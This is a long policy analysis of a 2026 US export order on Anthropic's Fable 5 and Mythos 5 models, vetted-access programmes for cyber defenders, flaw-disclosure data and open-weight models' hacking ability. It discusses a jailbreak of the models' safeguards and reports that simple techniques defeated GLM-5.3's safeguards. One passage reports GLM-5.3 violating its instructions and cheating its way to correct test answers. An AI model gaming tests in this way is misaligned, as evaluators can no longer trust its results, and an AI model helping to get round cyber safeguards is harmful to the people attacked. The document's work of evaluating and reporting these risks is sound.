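These tests are good evidence that the results in Amazon's report would have given an attacker little. They are weaker evidence about the jailbreak itself, which might unlock more than a few examples show. Anthropic maintains that the jailbreak exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but it had a commercial interest in saying so. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* offers some outside support, quoting a security researcher who reviewed the findings and thought Amazon's team had asked what "normal defenders would ask AI".

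The administration's version, as described by former White House AI adviser David Sacks, is very different. Sacks said the jailbreak made a "cyber weapon" operable, and that officials turned to export controls only after Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026). Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence. A person close to the company also told Reuters that officials had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it (Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026). The two sides' accounts are hard to reconcile using public information.

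In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told Congress that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" from Amazon's chief executive. S&P Global (2026) reports that he cited the government's own assessment of the risk and said that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of the department, makes such assessments. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers later tested both the original safeguards, which the order had treated as inadequate, and the improved ones, and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

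The jailbreak also doesn't explain why the order covered Mythos 5. Nobody needed a jailbreak to use that model's hacking abilities, because Anthropic relied on vetting its users. Lutnick seems to have accepted the value of vetting by 26 June, when he released the less restricted model first.

### The legal theory

Lutnick's order depended on three claims:

1. **Export law can control an AI model.** The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department place interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before.
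2. **Foreign military intelligence might obtain the model.** A separate regulation lets BIS require a licence when it sees an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.
3. **Letting a foreigner use the model counts as exporting it.** If the foreigner is in the United States, the law calls this a "deemed export" and treats it as sending the technology to that person's home country.

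The claim about military intelligence had the strongest factual basis, since any spy agency would want a model that finds and exploits flaws. But the regulation covers particular countries, and Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) finds no precedent for using it to require licences for everyone abroad. The best defence of that breadth is that a Russian officer could use an account opened in a third country, but he could also use one opened by an American, and the order did not restrict Americans.

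It is less clear that a model is "technology" in the legal sense. The regulations define technology as information required to develop, produce or use some other item, and Lutnick did not identify the item. The definition does include the word "models", but that wording dates from 1996 or earlier.

Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 Act requires for emerging technology (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026)). Kessler later said that is-informed letters don't need the interagency review that licence applications get. That may be true of the letters in general, but it doesn't settle whether the department could use its emerging-technology power this way.

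### Is using a model an export?

The order's treatment of remote use was its weakest part. BIS had issued advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software on someone else's server is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. Companies widely relied on these opinions, and Mayer Brown found all three still on the agency's website at the end of June. BIS took a similar view of penetration-testing software in 2022. In January 2026, the House of Representatives also passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give BIS authority over remote use. The bill would have been largely unnecessary if BIS already had that authority.

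Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that, under the regulations, a deemed export requires a "release" of technology or source code to a foreigner. BIS explained in 2016 that potential access alone is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. Someone using Fable 5 sends a prompt and gets an answer, but never sees the model's source code, architecture or weights (the numbers learned in training that make the model work).

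The government could reply that users can extract a model's abilities without seeing any of this. In distillation, a developer sends a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. The Harvard essay compares this to reconstructing a program's source code from its object code, the form that a computer runs. Engineers can sometimes do this, with difficulty, yet the regulations exclude object code from deemed exports. The comparison is persuasive on the law. The risk is still real, since Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of distilling its models, but requiring a licence for every foreign user is a crude way to stop the few who send enough questions to distil a model.

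Rozenshtein suggests a narrower theory, that some of the model's answers, such as instructions for building an attack tool, could be controlled technology. That theory would justify controlling dangerous answers, but a ban on all use would make sense only if Anthropic's filters couldn't reliably block those answers. The legal argument would then depend on the same disputed facts about the jailbreak.

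Anthropic had another possible defence, because the regulations exempt software that has been widely disseminated. This would have been awkward to combine with the argument about remote use, because it is hard to say that Anthropic has disseminated a model to customers who never receive it.

### The abandoned rule on model weights

The Biden administration had tried a different approach in January 2025 with its AI Diffusion Rule, which would have controlled exports of AI chips and the weights of advanced models. Weights are files, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model, so sending them abroad is much more like an ordinary export. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, saying it would have "stifled American innovation". It did not enforce the rule.

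The two approaches overlap when somebody moves the model itself, but differ for ordinary customers.

| Activity | Control on weights | Letter of 12 June |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic copies the model to a server abroad | Covered, subject to any exemptions | Covered |
| A foreign engineer at Anthropic in San Francisco handles the weights | Probably covered | Covered |
| A developer in Toronto sends Fable 5 a prompt | Not covered | Covered |
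| A Canadian on a temporary visa in Boston sends the same prompt | Not covered | Covered |

A control on weights would not have affected allied customers, but nor would it have prevented jailbreaks, which work through the ordinary service. Both approaches could affect foreign staff. Rozenshtein points out that such a control might keep out some of the researchers needed to fix the safeguards.

### A lawsuit without a ruling

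Legion LegalTech, an American company that had built its platform on Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, sued the government on 23 June, asking a federal court in Washington to cancel the order. It argued that the department had exceeded its powers under the 2018 Act and that the model was "informational material", a category that American sanctions law exempts from some controls.

Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, as its lawyers confirmed in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). The court therefore never ruled on the government's theory, and the government can try it again. Lutnick had already reserved the right to change the licence requirements if circumstances changed, according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*.

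### What an adversary could still use

The order reduced supply for 18 days, in that almost nobody outside Anthropic could use its two newest models, and only selected organisations got one of them back early. Switching off a service is also far more effective than trying to recall an exploit. Anthropic could end everyone's access in an evening, but Trenchant could not disable the tools that Peter Williams had sold.

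But an attacker could get the results in Amazon's report from GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 or Kimi K2.7, none of which the order covered. Lutnick explained the order by citing Chinese and Russian intelligence, but a licence requirement on an American company could not stop either from using a Chinese model.

The Mythos models' strongest abilities would have been harder to replace. In July, British and American government evaluators tested Kimi K3, a new Chinese open-weight model, on 41 known vulnerabilities in the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its own choosing, the most serious outcome, whereas the best closed models did so on about 20 of the vulnerabilities. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, note that the closed models ran with their safeguards disabled. The comparison therefore indicates what an attacker might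 gain from a jailbreak that defeated all the safeguards. The order makes some sense as a precaution against such a jailbreak, but much less as a response to the one Amazon is known to have found.

### Who lost access

The order used nationality to separate safe users from dangerous ones, so it treated a British hospital's security team the same as Russian military intelligence. In practice, Americans lost access too. The exemptions of 26 June favoured American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure, so foreign defenders waited longer. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the loss of access stunted allies' cyber capabilities. Woodward and Rogoyski add that businesses and government users in allied countries had no warning and no contractual remedy.

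Some companies depended on the models indirectly. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, warned clients to look for sales platforms and coding tools that automatically sent requests to the two models. A company might also have to work out which of its employees were foreign nationals before it could use a controlled model again.

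More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter on 14 June asking the administration to lift the restrictions. Defenders could still use older models during the shutdown, so the direct harm may have been modest, but there is no public data on how many flaws went unfound or unfixed.

One drawback for defenders remained after the order ended. To satisfy the government, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and blocks dangerous ones. It stops Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, but it also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Fable 5 passes blocked requests to the less capable Opus 4.8, so a programmer trying to fix a flaw may get weaker help.

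### The government's best case

A credible company had told officials about a jailbreak of a model that had just gone on public sale. If the jailbreak was serious, attackers could use it that weekend, and an ordinary rule would have taken months. The government could reverse the order if the jailbreak turned out to be trivial, and it did reverse the order in less than three weeks. The talks also produced a better safeguard against the reported technique and a promise of earlier government access to future models.

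The export lawyer Dilyn Loveless argues that export controls have always covered intangible technology and that a frontier model is exactly the kind of dual-use capability they exist to govern (Loveless, in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*). Anthropic had helped to make that case by warning how dangerous Mythos could be. The security researcher Peter Girnus wrote that if "you describe your product as a munition in every press release", a government will eventually believe you, but he also thinks that earlier attempts to restrict software exports, such as the 1990s encryption controls, generally failed (Kahn 2026, in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*).

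This is a good argument for a brief pause while experts examined the jailbreak, but a poor one for restricting only foreigners, since an American criminal could have typed the same prompts. It also doesn't explain why vetted users of Mythos 5 had to lose access.

### Suspicions of retaliation

Critics suspected a political motive because the administration was already in a dispute with Anthropic, which had refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Trump told federal agencies in February to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon declared the company a "supply chain risk". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export order. Courts have since split over the Pentagon dispute. A federal judge ruled for Anthropic in August, but an appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude in a separate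 case, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*.

Hegseth's reaction is not evidence of why Lutnick acted. There is also some evidence that officials were worried about more than one company. They asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at first, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). OpenAI agreed without a known export order. But the administration could have answered much of the suspicion by publishing a technical threshold and applying it to every developer.

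### How allies reacted

Some foreign commentators took the shutdown as proof that their countries needed their own AI. In India, Kohli (2026) pointed out in *The AI Kill Switch, And Why Sovereign AI Just Became Non-Negotiable* that businesses had lost overnight a model they had built their work on. Théodore Christakis, a legal scholar based in France, disagreed with the more alarmed European reactions. He wrote in *The Anthropic episode* that the order may have been misguided or disproportionate, but it was not a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe.

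Christakis is probably right about the motive, but an ally that depends on a model loses access to it whatever the motive was. Woodward and Rogoyski, who work at a British university, doubt that most countries could afford to train competing frontier models. They recommend cheaper protections, including negotiating guaranteed access and using open-weight models. They also caution that the danger is mostly in the future, because most successful intrusions still exploit basic security failings.

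This loss of confidence could hurt the United States later. In CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, William Reinsch, who once ran American export controls, argues that strict controls encourage customers to find or develop alternatives, as happened with night vision equipment, communications satellites and encryption. He thinks weak controls fail too, because some exports will always reach China and Russia. Eighteen days is too short to test his prediction, but customers now know that Washington can make an American model unavailable without notice.

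### Controls after the order

By December 2026 the government had moved towards three other ways of controlling advanced AI. They apply at different points, and none restricts all foreign users as the order did.

**Review before release.** The framework in the June executive order lets the government test a model before customers depend on it, so officials can raise a problem without shutting down a service. Anthropic promised to give designated agencies early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, and to share significant jailbreaks quickly. Taking part is voluntary, but Kessler told Congress that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the framework. The export order is therefore still useful to the government as a threat, even though it was withdrawn.

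Review alone might not prevent another shutdown, since American and British officials tested Fable 5's safeguards before its release. The government also needs a standard for deciding which jailbreaks found after release are serious. Anthropic is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The standard would score a jailbreak by how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. Amazon's jailbreak would apparently score low on the first measure. The developers have a commercial interest in setting a high bar for government action, so officials would have reason to check the scores themselves.

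On 29 September companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI. Reuters reported in December that six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. These measures concern how a company manages its models, not the nationality of its customers. They could reduce the risk of theft by an insider such as Williams, provided the auditors can examine the people who run the controls.

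Since 19 November, a US rule has required exporters to get licences for advanced AI chips used in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained that month. Chinese laboratories had been using American chips in other countries without importing them. The rule restricts this remote use by controlling a physical product, so it has a much firmer basis in export law than the June letter. It is also aimed at one country's companies. The rule could make training and running competing models harder for Chinese developers, but it does not settle whether a foreigner who sends a prompt to an American model has received an export.

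## Access for vetted defenders through Project Glasswing and OpenAI's tiers

The two leading American AI developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, were already using vetted access to separate defenders from attackers when the export order arrived. Under this system, a company offers its model's strongest hacking abilities only to users whose identity and purpose it has checked. Anthropic started with a short list of large organisations, while OpenAI let a much wider group apply. The companies on Anthropic's list have since disclosed far more flaws in their own products, but in open-source software, fixes have fallen well behind the discovery of flaws.

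### Who gets in and what they can do

Anthropic itself chose the first members of Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* names twelve launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and Anthropic, and mentions more than 40 other organisations without naming them. Members could use Claude Mythos Preview for defensive work on their own software and on open-source software. Anthropic charged $25 per million input tokens (short pieces of text) and $125 per million output tokens. It set aside $100 million in credits to cover members' use.

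In June Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations from over 15 countries, including power, water and healthcare providers. It looked for software whose failure would be catastrophic. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) estimates that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. New members also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements.

OpenAI launched its programme in February, with OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026). Individuals verify their identity online and companies apply through an OpenAI representative, according to the website Botcrawl. In May there were three levels of access, which OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates with a known flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites:

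- Ordinary GPT-5.5 refuses to write an exploit and offers a program that checks for vulnerable versions.
- With Trusted Access, GPT-5.5 writes a working exploit and a vulnerable server to test it on, but won't help attack a live website.
- GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI gave to a smaller group, prepares the attack on the live site and tries it out on the test server.

OpenAI trained the Cyber version mainly to refuse less, so the levels differ more in what they permit than in skill. The request in the last example includes no proof that the user is authorized to attack the site, so OpenAI must rely largely on what it learned about the customer beforehand.

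In August OpenAI released GPT-5.6-Cyber and announced two tiers for Daybreak, its wider programme for defenders. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that the leading models had been refusing many defenders' requests. OpenAI blocked GPT-6 Astra from writing exploits at launch and planned to give Daybreak users more access later, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*.

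Anthropic moved closer to OpenAI's approach in October, when it merged Glasswing with a separate programme for security professionals (Anthropic, *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*, 2026). Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* describes the merged programme's three tiers in detail.

| Tier | Who can apply | What it allows | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
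| Defense Access | Infrastructure operators of any size, small security firms, open-source maintainers, researchers with a record of reported flaws | Incident response, malware analysis, finding and confirming flaws | A few days |
| Red Team Access | Organisations only | Authorised penetration testing as well | A few weeks |
| Specialized Access | Organisations authorised to test systems such as power grids and interbank transfers; existing Glasswing members | The most, with the fewest blocks | Case by case, with the US government |

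Anthropic tested the tiers on multi-stage attacks. The safeguards on its public model stopped every attempt at the first prompt. Defense Access blocked 46 of 50 attempts. Red Team Access blocked none, and the model completed 34 of the 50, the same success rate as with no safeguards. Anthropic still blocks Red Team Access users from using the model to deploy ransomware or damage physical systems. For most other attacks, protection against misuse by an admitted customer comes from monitoring and the initial vetting.

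### What a developer can do after the sale

Exploit brokers also decide in private whom to trust. An approved AI customer could be working for someone else, like the American company through which Netragard supplied Hacking Team. OpenAI forbids customers from sharing Trusted Access with outside users or building it into products for their own clients, but it can enforce this rule only when it notices a violation.

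A developer is more likely than a broker to notice misuse, because requests to a hosted model pass through systems the developer can monitor. A broker hands over the code and may never learn how the buyer uses it. Anthropic requires Project Glasswing members to let it retain their data to look for misuse, although in October it expected to offer an option without retention within weeks. OpenAI may restrict its most permissive models where it can see little about the user, such as on other companies' platforms. Since June it has also required stronger login security from individuals who use those models, which makes an approved account harder to steal.

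A developer can also end access, as Anthropic did for everyone in June, but this stops only future work. A customer who has already used the model to write an exploit keeps the exploit, and the developer, like a broker after a sale, cannot take it back.

Monitoring has limits too, because a request to break into a company's VPN looks the same whether or not the company hired the tester. The retained data may also include details of customers' unpatched flaws, which would make it valuable to a thief. An AI company that keeps such records needs to protect them from insiders like Peter Williams, the manager who stole Trenchant's exploits.

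### What changed at the firms with access

The best evidence on Glasswing's effect comes from *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026), a study by an economist at Queen Mary University of London. It covers all 176,384 flaws published in the main international database between January 2024 and October 2026, plus 720 that appeared only in a Chinese one. It compares 13 Glasswing firms (the launch partners and IBM, which joined in May) with 267 Chinese firms, which could not join because Anthropic had barred Chinese-owned companies from its models since September 2025.

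The main estimate covers the six months before and after the launch. For each firm and month, Mosk took log(1 + *N*), where *N* is the number of flaws published in that firm's products. He removed lasting differences between firms and changes common to all firms in a given month, then estimated how much the Glasswing firms' disclosures changed relative to the Chinese firms'. The estimate was 0.784, a relative increase of roughly 120%, since e^0.784 is about 2.19. For a firm that previously had 29 flaws published a month, this means about 36 more.

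Other comparisons give different sizes of effect. Most of the percentages below are converted from the study's logarithmic estimates in the same way.

| Comparison | Period | Estimated change |
|---|---|---|
| 267 Chinese firms | October 2025 – September 2026 | +120% |
| The same, allowing for the Glasswing firms' earlier trend | January 2024 – September 2026 | +99% |
| 27 named Chinese technology firms | October 2025 – September 2026 | about +90% |
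| 26 large non-Chinese firms | October 2025 – May 2026 | +40% |
| 267 Chinese firms, with a pretend launch in April 2025 | October 2024 – September 2025 | −3% (no effect) |

The 40% figure deserves more attention than a robustness check usually gets, because the non-Chinese firms resemble the Glasswing members more closely than the Chinese firms do. It is also less certain, narrowly missing the usual threshold for statistical significance on one test and meeting it on another. The comparison ends in May because the non-Chinese firms could have joined Glasswing after that, so it covers only two months of access. The comparison with Chinese firms also shows a smaller effect in those months, which explains part of the difference between the two estimates.

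Another part of the 120% may come from access to other American models, which Chinese firms could not use either. Mosk allowed for this by adding a separate term for the months since February, when Anthropic released Opus 4.6, and still found an effect of Mythos. But that adjustment can't fully separate the effect of Mythos from that of models released after the launch, such as GPT-5.5.

The identity of the finders raises a similar doubt. The firms' own teams went from about 4 credited discoveries per firm a month to 32, which is strong evidence that the model helped them. But those teams account for only about a third of the total rise, or two fifths on a broader definition. Reports from outsiders roughly tripled, and most of those outsiders presumably had no access to Mythos.

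The number of high-impact flaws rose to about two and a half times its earlier level. Flaws that no automatic test can confirm, such as missing permission checks, increased about as much as those that a crash reveals.

Mosk also followed 7,237 outside researchers, many of whom earn bug bounties. After the launch, researchers who had worked only on Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws in that code and about two and a half times as many in other non-Chinese firms' code. Some of the fall may reflect an earlier trend, but there was no sign that these researchers stopped looking for flaws. If they did move to other firms' code, firms without the model gained some of the attention that the Glasswing firms no longer needed.

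The share of the Glasswing firms' flaws that attackers exploited within a month fell by about two thirds, from 1.4%, because the total number of flaws grew. The number exploited stayed at about 6.5 a month across all 13 firms and did not change relative to the large non-Chinese firms. This is less encouraging than the study's abstract, which concludes that AI helped defenders find and fix more flaws before attackers exploited them. If defenders were getting to flaws first, the number of zero-days in attackers' hands should have fallen, and it had not. Mosk notes that most of the zero-days that attackers used in those months probably predate the launch, so any benefit would take longer to appear. The numbers are also too small to detect a moderate change in either direction.

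The study counts published flaws and vendors' fixes but doesn't measure whether users installed the fixes. Anthropic also chose firms with large security teams, which may have been better able than most to use the model, so the result may not apply to a municipal water utility.

### Why repairs fell behind

Glasswing partners can fix their own products without telling anyone outside. For open-source software, Anthropic's models produce a list of suspected flaws, and one of six outside security firms reproduces each one, judges its severity and writes a report for the maintainer. Anthropic also sends some findings directly to maintainers without that check. It normally gives maintainers 90 days before publishing the details. VulnCheck, a company that tracks exploited flaws, notes that Anthropic can add 14 days if a fix is close.

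Anthropic publishes a ledger of these findings, while brokers publish nothing comparable. Each entry starts as a hash, a digital fingerprint computed from the flaw's details, so outsiders can later check that Anthropic did not change them.

Anthropic's dashboard listed 37,966 suspected flaws on 2 November (Anthropic, 2026). Outside firms had reviewed 6,376 and confirmed 6,009, but only 1,862 of the reviewed findings had reached maintainers. Another 3,225 findings had gone directly to maintainers. Earlier figures come from Openwall (2026), a security mailing list that quoted the dashboard in May, and from *Policy Pulse* in September.

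| Date in 2026 | Reported to maintainers | Known to be patched | No known patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May | 1,596 | 97 | 1,499 |
| Early September | 2,300 | 421 | 1,879 |
| 2 November | 5,087 | 629 | 4,458 |

Reports rose from about 50 a week over the summer to roughly 300 a week in the autumn, while patches stayed at a little over 20 a week. At that pace, the maintainers would need nearly four years to clear the November backlog. The actual workload is probably smaller, because the reports sent directly include false alarms and some of the newest ones had only just arrived. Still, finding more flaws would do little to speed up the repairs.

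VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives a harsher assessment, counting only 217 ledger entries marked fixed, 15 more than in September. The review found 4,866 others that had been reported to maintainers, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026). Together, these figures nearly match the dashboard's 5,087 reports, so the disagreement is about how many are fixed.

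The 217 is probably too low. The ledger reveals a flaw's details only when its disclosure period ends, so some patched flaws may not yet carry the label. The dashboard added 208 patches over roughly the two months in which VulnCheck counted 15. According to Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026), the ledger also leaves out what partners such as Microsoft and Cisco fix in their own software. The ledger's more than 1,600 duplicates don't show that other people were finding the same flaws while Anthropic's reports waited, as VulnCheck suggests, because Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a repeat of another of Anthropic's own findings.

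VulnCheck's complaints about quality are stronger. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) compared severity ratings for findings that both Claude and the maintainer had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them critical or high, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. He also found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. Anthropic's 94.2% confirmation rate overstates how many reports are useful, because it includes flaws that were already known and flaws that a maintainer is unlikely to fix.

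Anthropic largely agrees about the bottleneck, and conceded in October that Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk enough (Anthropic, 2026). Partners told it they had found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, but fewer than half of the partners disclosed how many they had patched. Its new OSS Scanner offers free scans to open-source projects that ask for them (Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software*, 2026). This avoids sending unwanted reports, but VulnCheck argues that it leaves maintainers to check the reports. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had rejected 19 of 34 published scanner reports as not being vulnerabilities and confirmed only six, all of low severity.

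AI can write patches too, but less reliably. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to fix six complex flaws, using OpenAI's and Anthropic's vetted access. Few of the patches closed every known route of attack without changing how the program behaved. Some passed the tests but left the underlying mistake in place. Newer models may do better, but a maintainer would still have to review a patch that millions of people will install.

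The same pressure extends well beyond Anthropic's reports. In November the technology site Clubic reported that more than 100,000 flaws had been recorded in 2026, over twice the total for 2025, while the share that attackers exploit had stayed near 1.4%. The share was similar for AI-found flaws, with VulnCheck confirming exploitation of 14 out of 1,061, or 1.3%, in the first half of the year. Because the total doubled and the share held steady, attackers exploited about twice as many flaws. At a rate of 1.4%, defenders have to assess about 70 flaws for each one that attackers use, usually without knowing in advance which one it will be.

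### Should private companies choose who is protected?

Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes the two developers as a new centre of power because they help decide which defenders get the best tools. The first Glasswing list shows why this bothers people. Every launch partner was based in the United States, and they included Amazon, an Anthropic investor, and the security vendors CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, whose competitors had to wait. No public body set the criteria, and Anthropic did not name most of the other members.

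Anthropic replies that somebody had to get access first. In June, it expected many other AI companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. Early access helps defenders most before then, because they can fix flaws that attackers don't yet have the means to find. Starting with large vendors was sensible because a fix to Windows or Chrome protects people who will never have access to Mythos.

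This is a good argument for a short list at first, but it weakens with time. The head start is no help with a flaw found in May that is still unpatched when rivals catch up, and thousands of open-source flaws could end up like that. Meanwhile, a small hospital that waits for access falls further behind. Anthropic said in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would probably need the most advanced tools. Independent researchers and regional hospitals could apply for Mythos-class models in October, six months after the first partners began.

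OpenAI's wider verification answers part of the objection, because people can apply without being on a preselected list. It also creates more accounts to check and monitor. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasted the two approaches in April. Nobody has published data on how often either company wrongly admits or rejects customers, so outsiders can't judge which approach balances those errors better.

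Chinese companies remain the hardest case. Mosk compares their exclusion to an export control set by a private firm. The exclusion also affects people outside China, since attackers use flaws in Chinese routers and cameras to build large networks of infected devices. But under China's reporting rule, a manufacturer that found such a flaw with Mythos would have to report it to the Chinese government.

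## Open-weight models and resold accounts

Vetted access protects people only while those who fail the vetting can't get a good enough model elsewhere. By autumn 2026 attackers had two main alternatives. They could download an open-weight model or buy time on someone else's account with an American developer.

### How far behind the open models are

The British and American test of Kimi K3 in July suggested that open models were still a poor substitute for the best closed ones. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its own choosing through any of the 41 Chrome flaws. On The Last Ones, the small simulated network that Mythos Preview completed in April, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average. The most capable American models reached 28.5, and GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the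 Chinese company Z.ai released in June, reached 11.

Kimi K3 completed the network once in ten attempts, while the two best closed models completed it six and seven times. One success in ten may be enough for an attacker who can keep trying cheaply. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that a full-length run cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open model, compared with about $85 for Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6. But this network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and a real company might notice the nine failures.

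Evaluators often express the gap as a delay. They find the closed model that an open one matches and compare the two release dates. The table combines results from AISI, CAISI (2026) and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI.

| Open model | Test | Comparable closed model | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | AISI, 70 short tasks | Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 5 months |
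| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | AISI, 70 short tasks | Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, simulated networks | Opus 4.5 | just under 7 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, overall cyber ability | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | Epoch AI, index of cyber tests | Best closed models of early 2026 | 6–7 months |

AISI had measured delays of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025, so the gap seems to have narrowed. Epoch AI's figure for GLM-5.3 comes from different tests and doesn't show that the gap has widened again.

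GLM-5.3 superseded the Kimi K3 result within weeks. When the model launched in August, Z.ai gave access only to selected security partners, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). By early September anyone could download the weights, which made those restrictions largely ineffective. Blanco's *GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that the model built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. In June Anthropic had expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months, but by this measure it took about three.

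Anthropic's researchers also found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, 2026). Anthropic competes with Z.ai and benefits if customers think open models are dangerous, but government evaluators broadly agree with it about the model's ability. In September, CAISI rated GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Japan's AI Safety Institute found it more than twice as good at developing exploit code as its predecessor, according to 日本時事新聞 (*中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価*, 2026).

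Test scores can overstate a model's ability, however. The security firm Irregular saw GLM-5.3 succeed at multistage attacks, but in separate evaluations the model violated its instructions and reached some correct answers by cheating (Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*).

### Exploits from published fixes

The most concrete evidence on n-days comes from an Epoch AI experiment with Firefox. Mozilla publishes security fixes in Firefox's source code before it ships them to users. During the time between, known as the patch gap, anyone can read a fix that users don't yet have.

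In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested whether GLM-5.3 could do this with Firefox. For each version, the model got the browser, a few simple tools and the information that was public on the release date, and worked alone for up to 48 hours. An attack counted as successful if just opening a web page let the attacker take a file from the visitor's computer. GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October, at a computing cost of about $1,000 each. The fastest attempt took 12 hours, and no provider of the model refused or blocked the work.

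Several details limit what follows from this:

- The $1,000 leaves out preparation. Epoch AI spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox research, including preliminary tests and building a realistic offline environment.
- Attacks on the newest versions also needed a second flaw that nobody had published. Epoch AI reported it, and Mozilla fixed it in Firefox 159 on 27 October, which should make similar attacks harder.
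- The six versions are three main releases and a minor update to each, according to KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026). An attack on one version may well have carried over to the next, so these were probably not six independent tests.
- Similar attacks on Chrome failed, after another $100,000 or so of computing. Ament and colleagues caution that better prompts or a stronger open model might succeed.

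Even so, the cost is low enough to matter to the exploit trade. Six versions in 40 days is about 55 a year. If an attacker could break each one for $1,000, a year of access would cost about $55,000, with interruptions after each update while the model built the next exploit. Vulnerabilities Brokerage International once asked $105,000 for exclusive use of one Firefox exploit. The comparison is rough, because the two products may not give the same access and the attacker would also have to pay for preparation. But a series of exploits that each last a week could replace some of the long-lived ones that brokers sell.

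Tests of closed models had already shown that hiding source code is only a partial defence. Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* reports that Mythos Preview built 8 working exploits from 18 Firefox patches. It also built 8 complete exploit chains from 21 patches to the core of Windows, whose source code is not public, and each chain gave an ordinary user full control. Ament and colleagues have not tested open models on closed software, but they expect the threat to grow.

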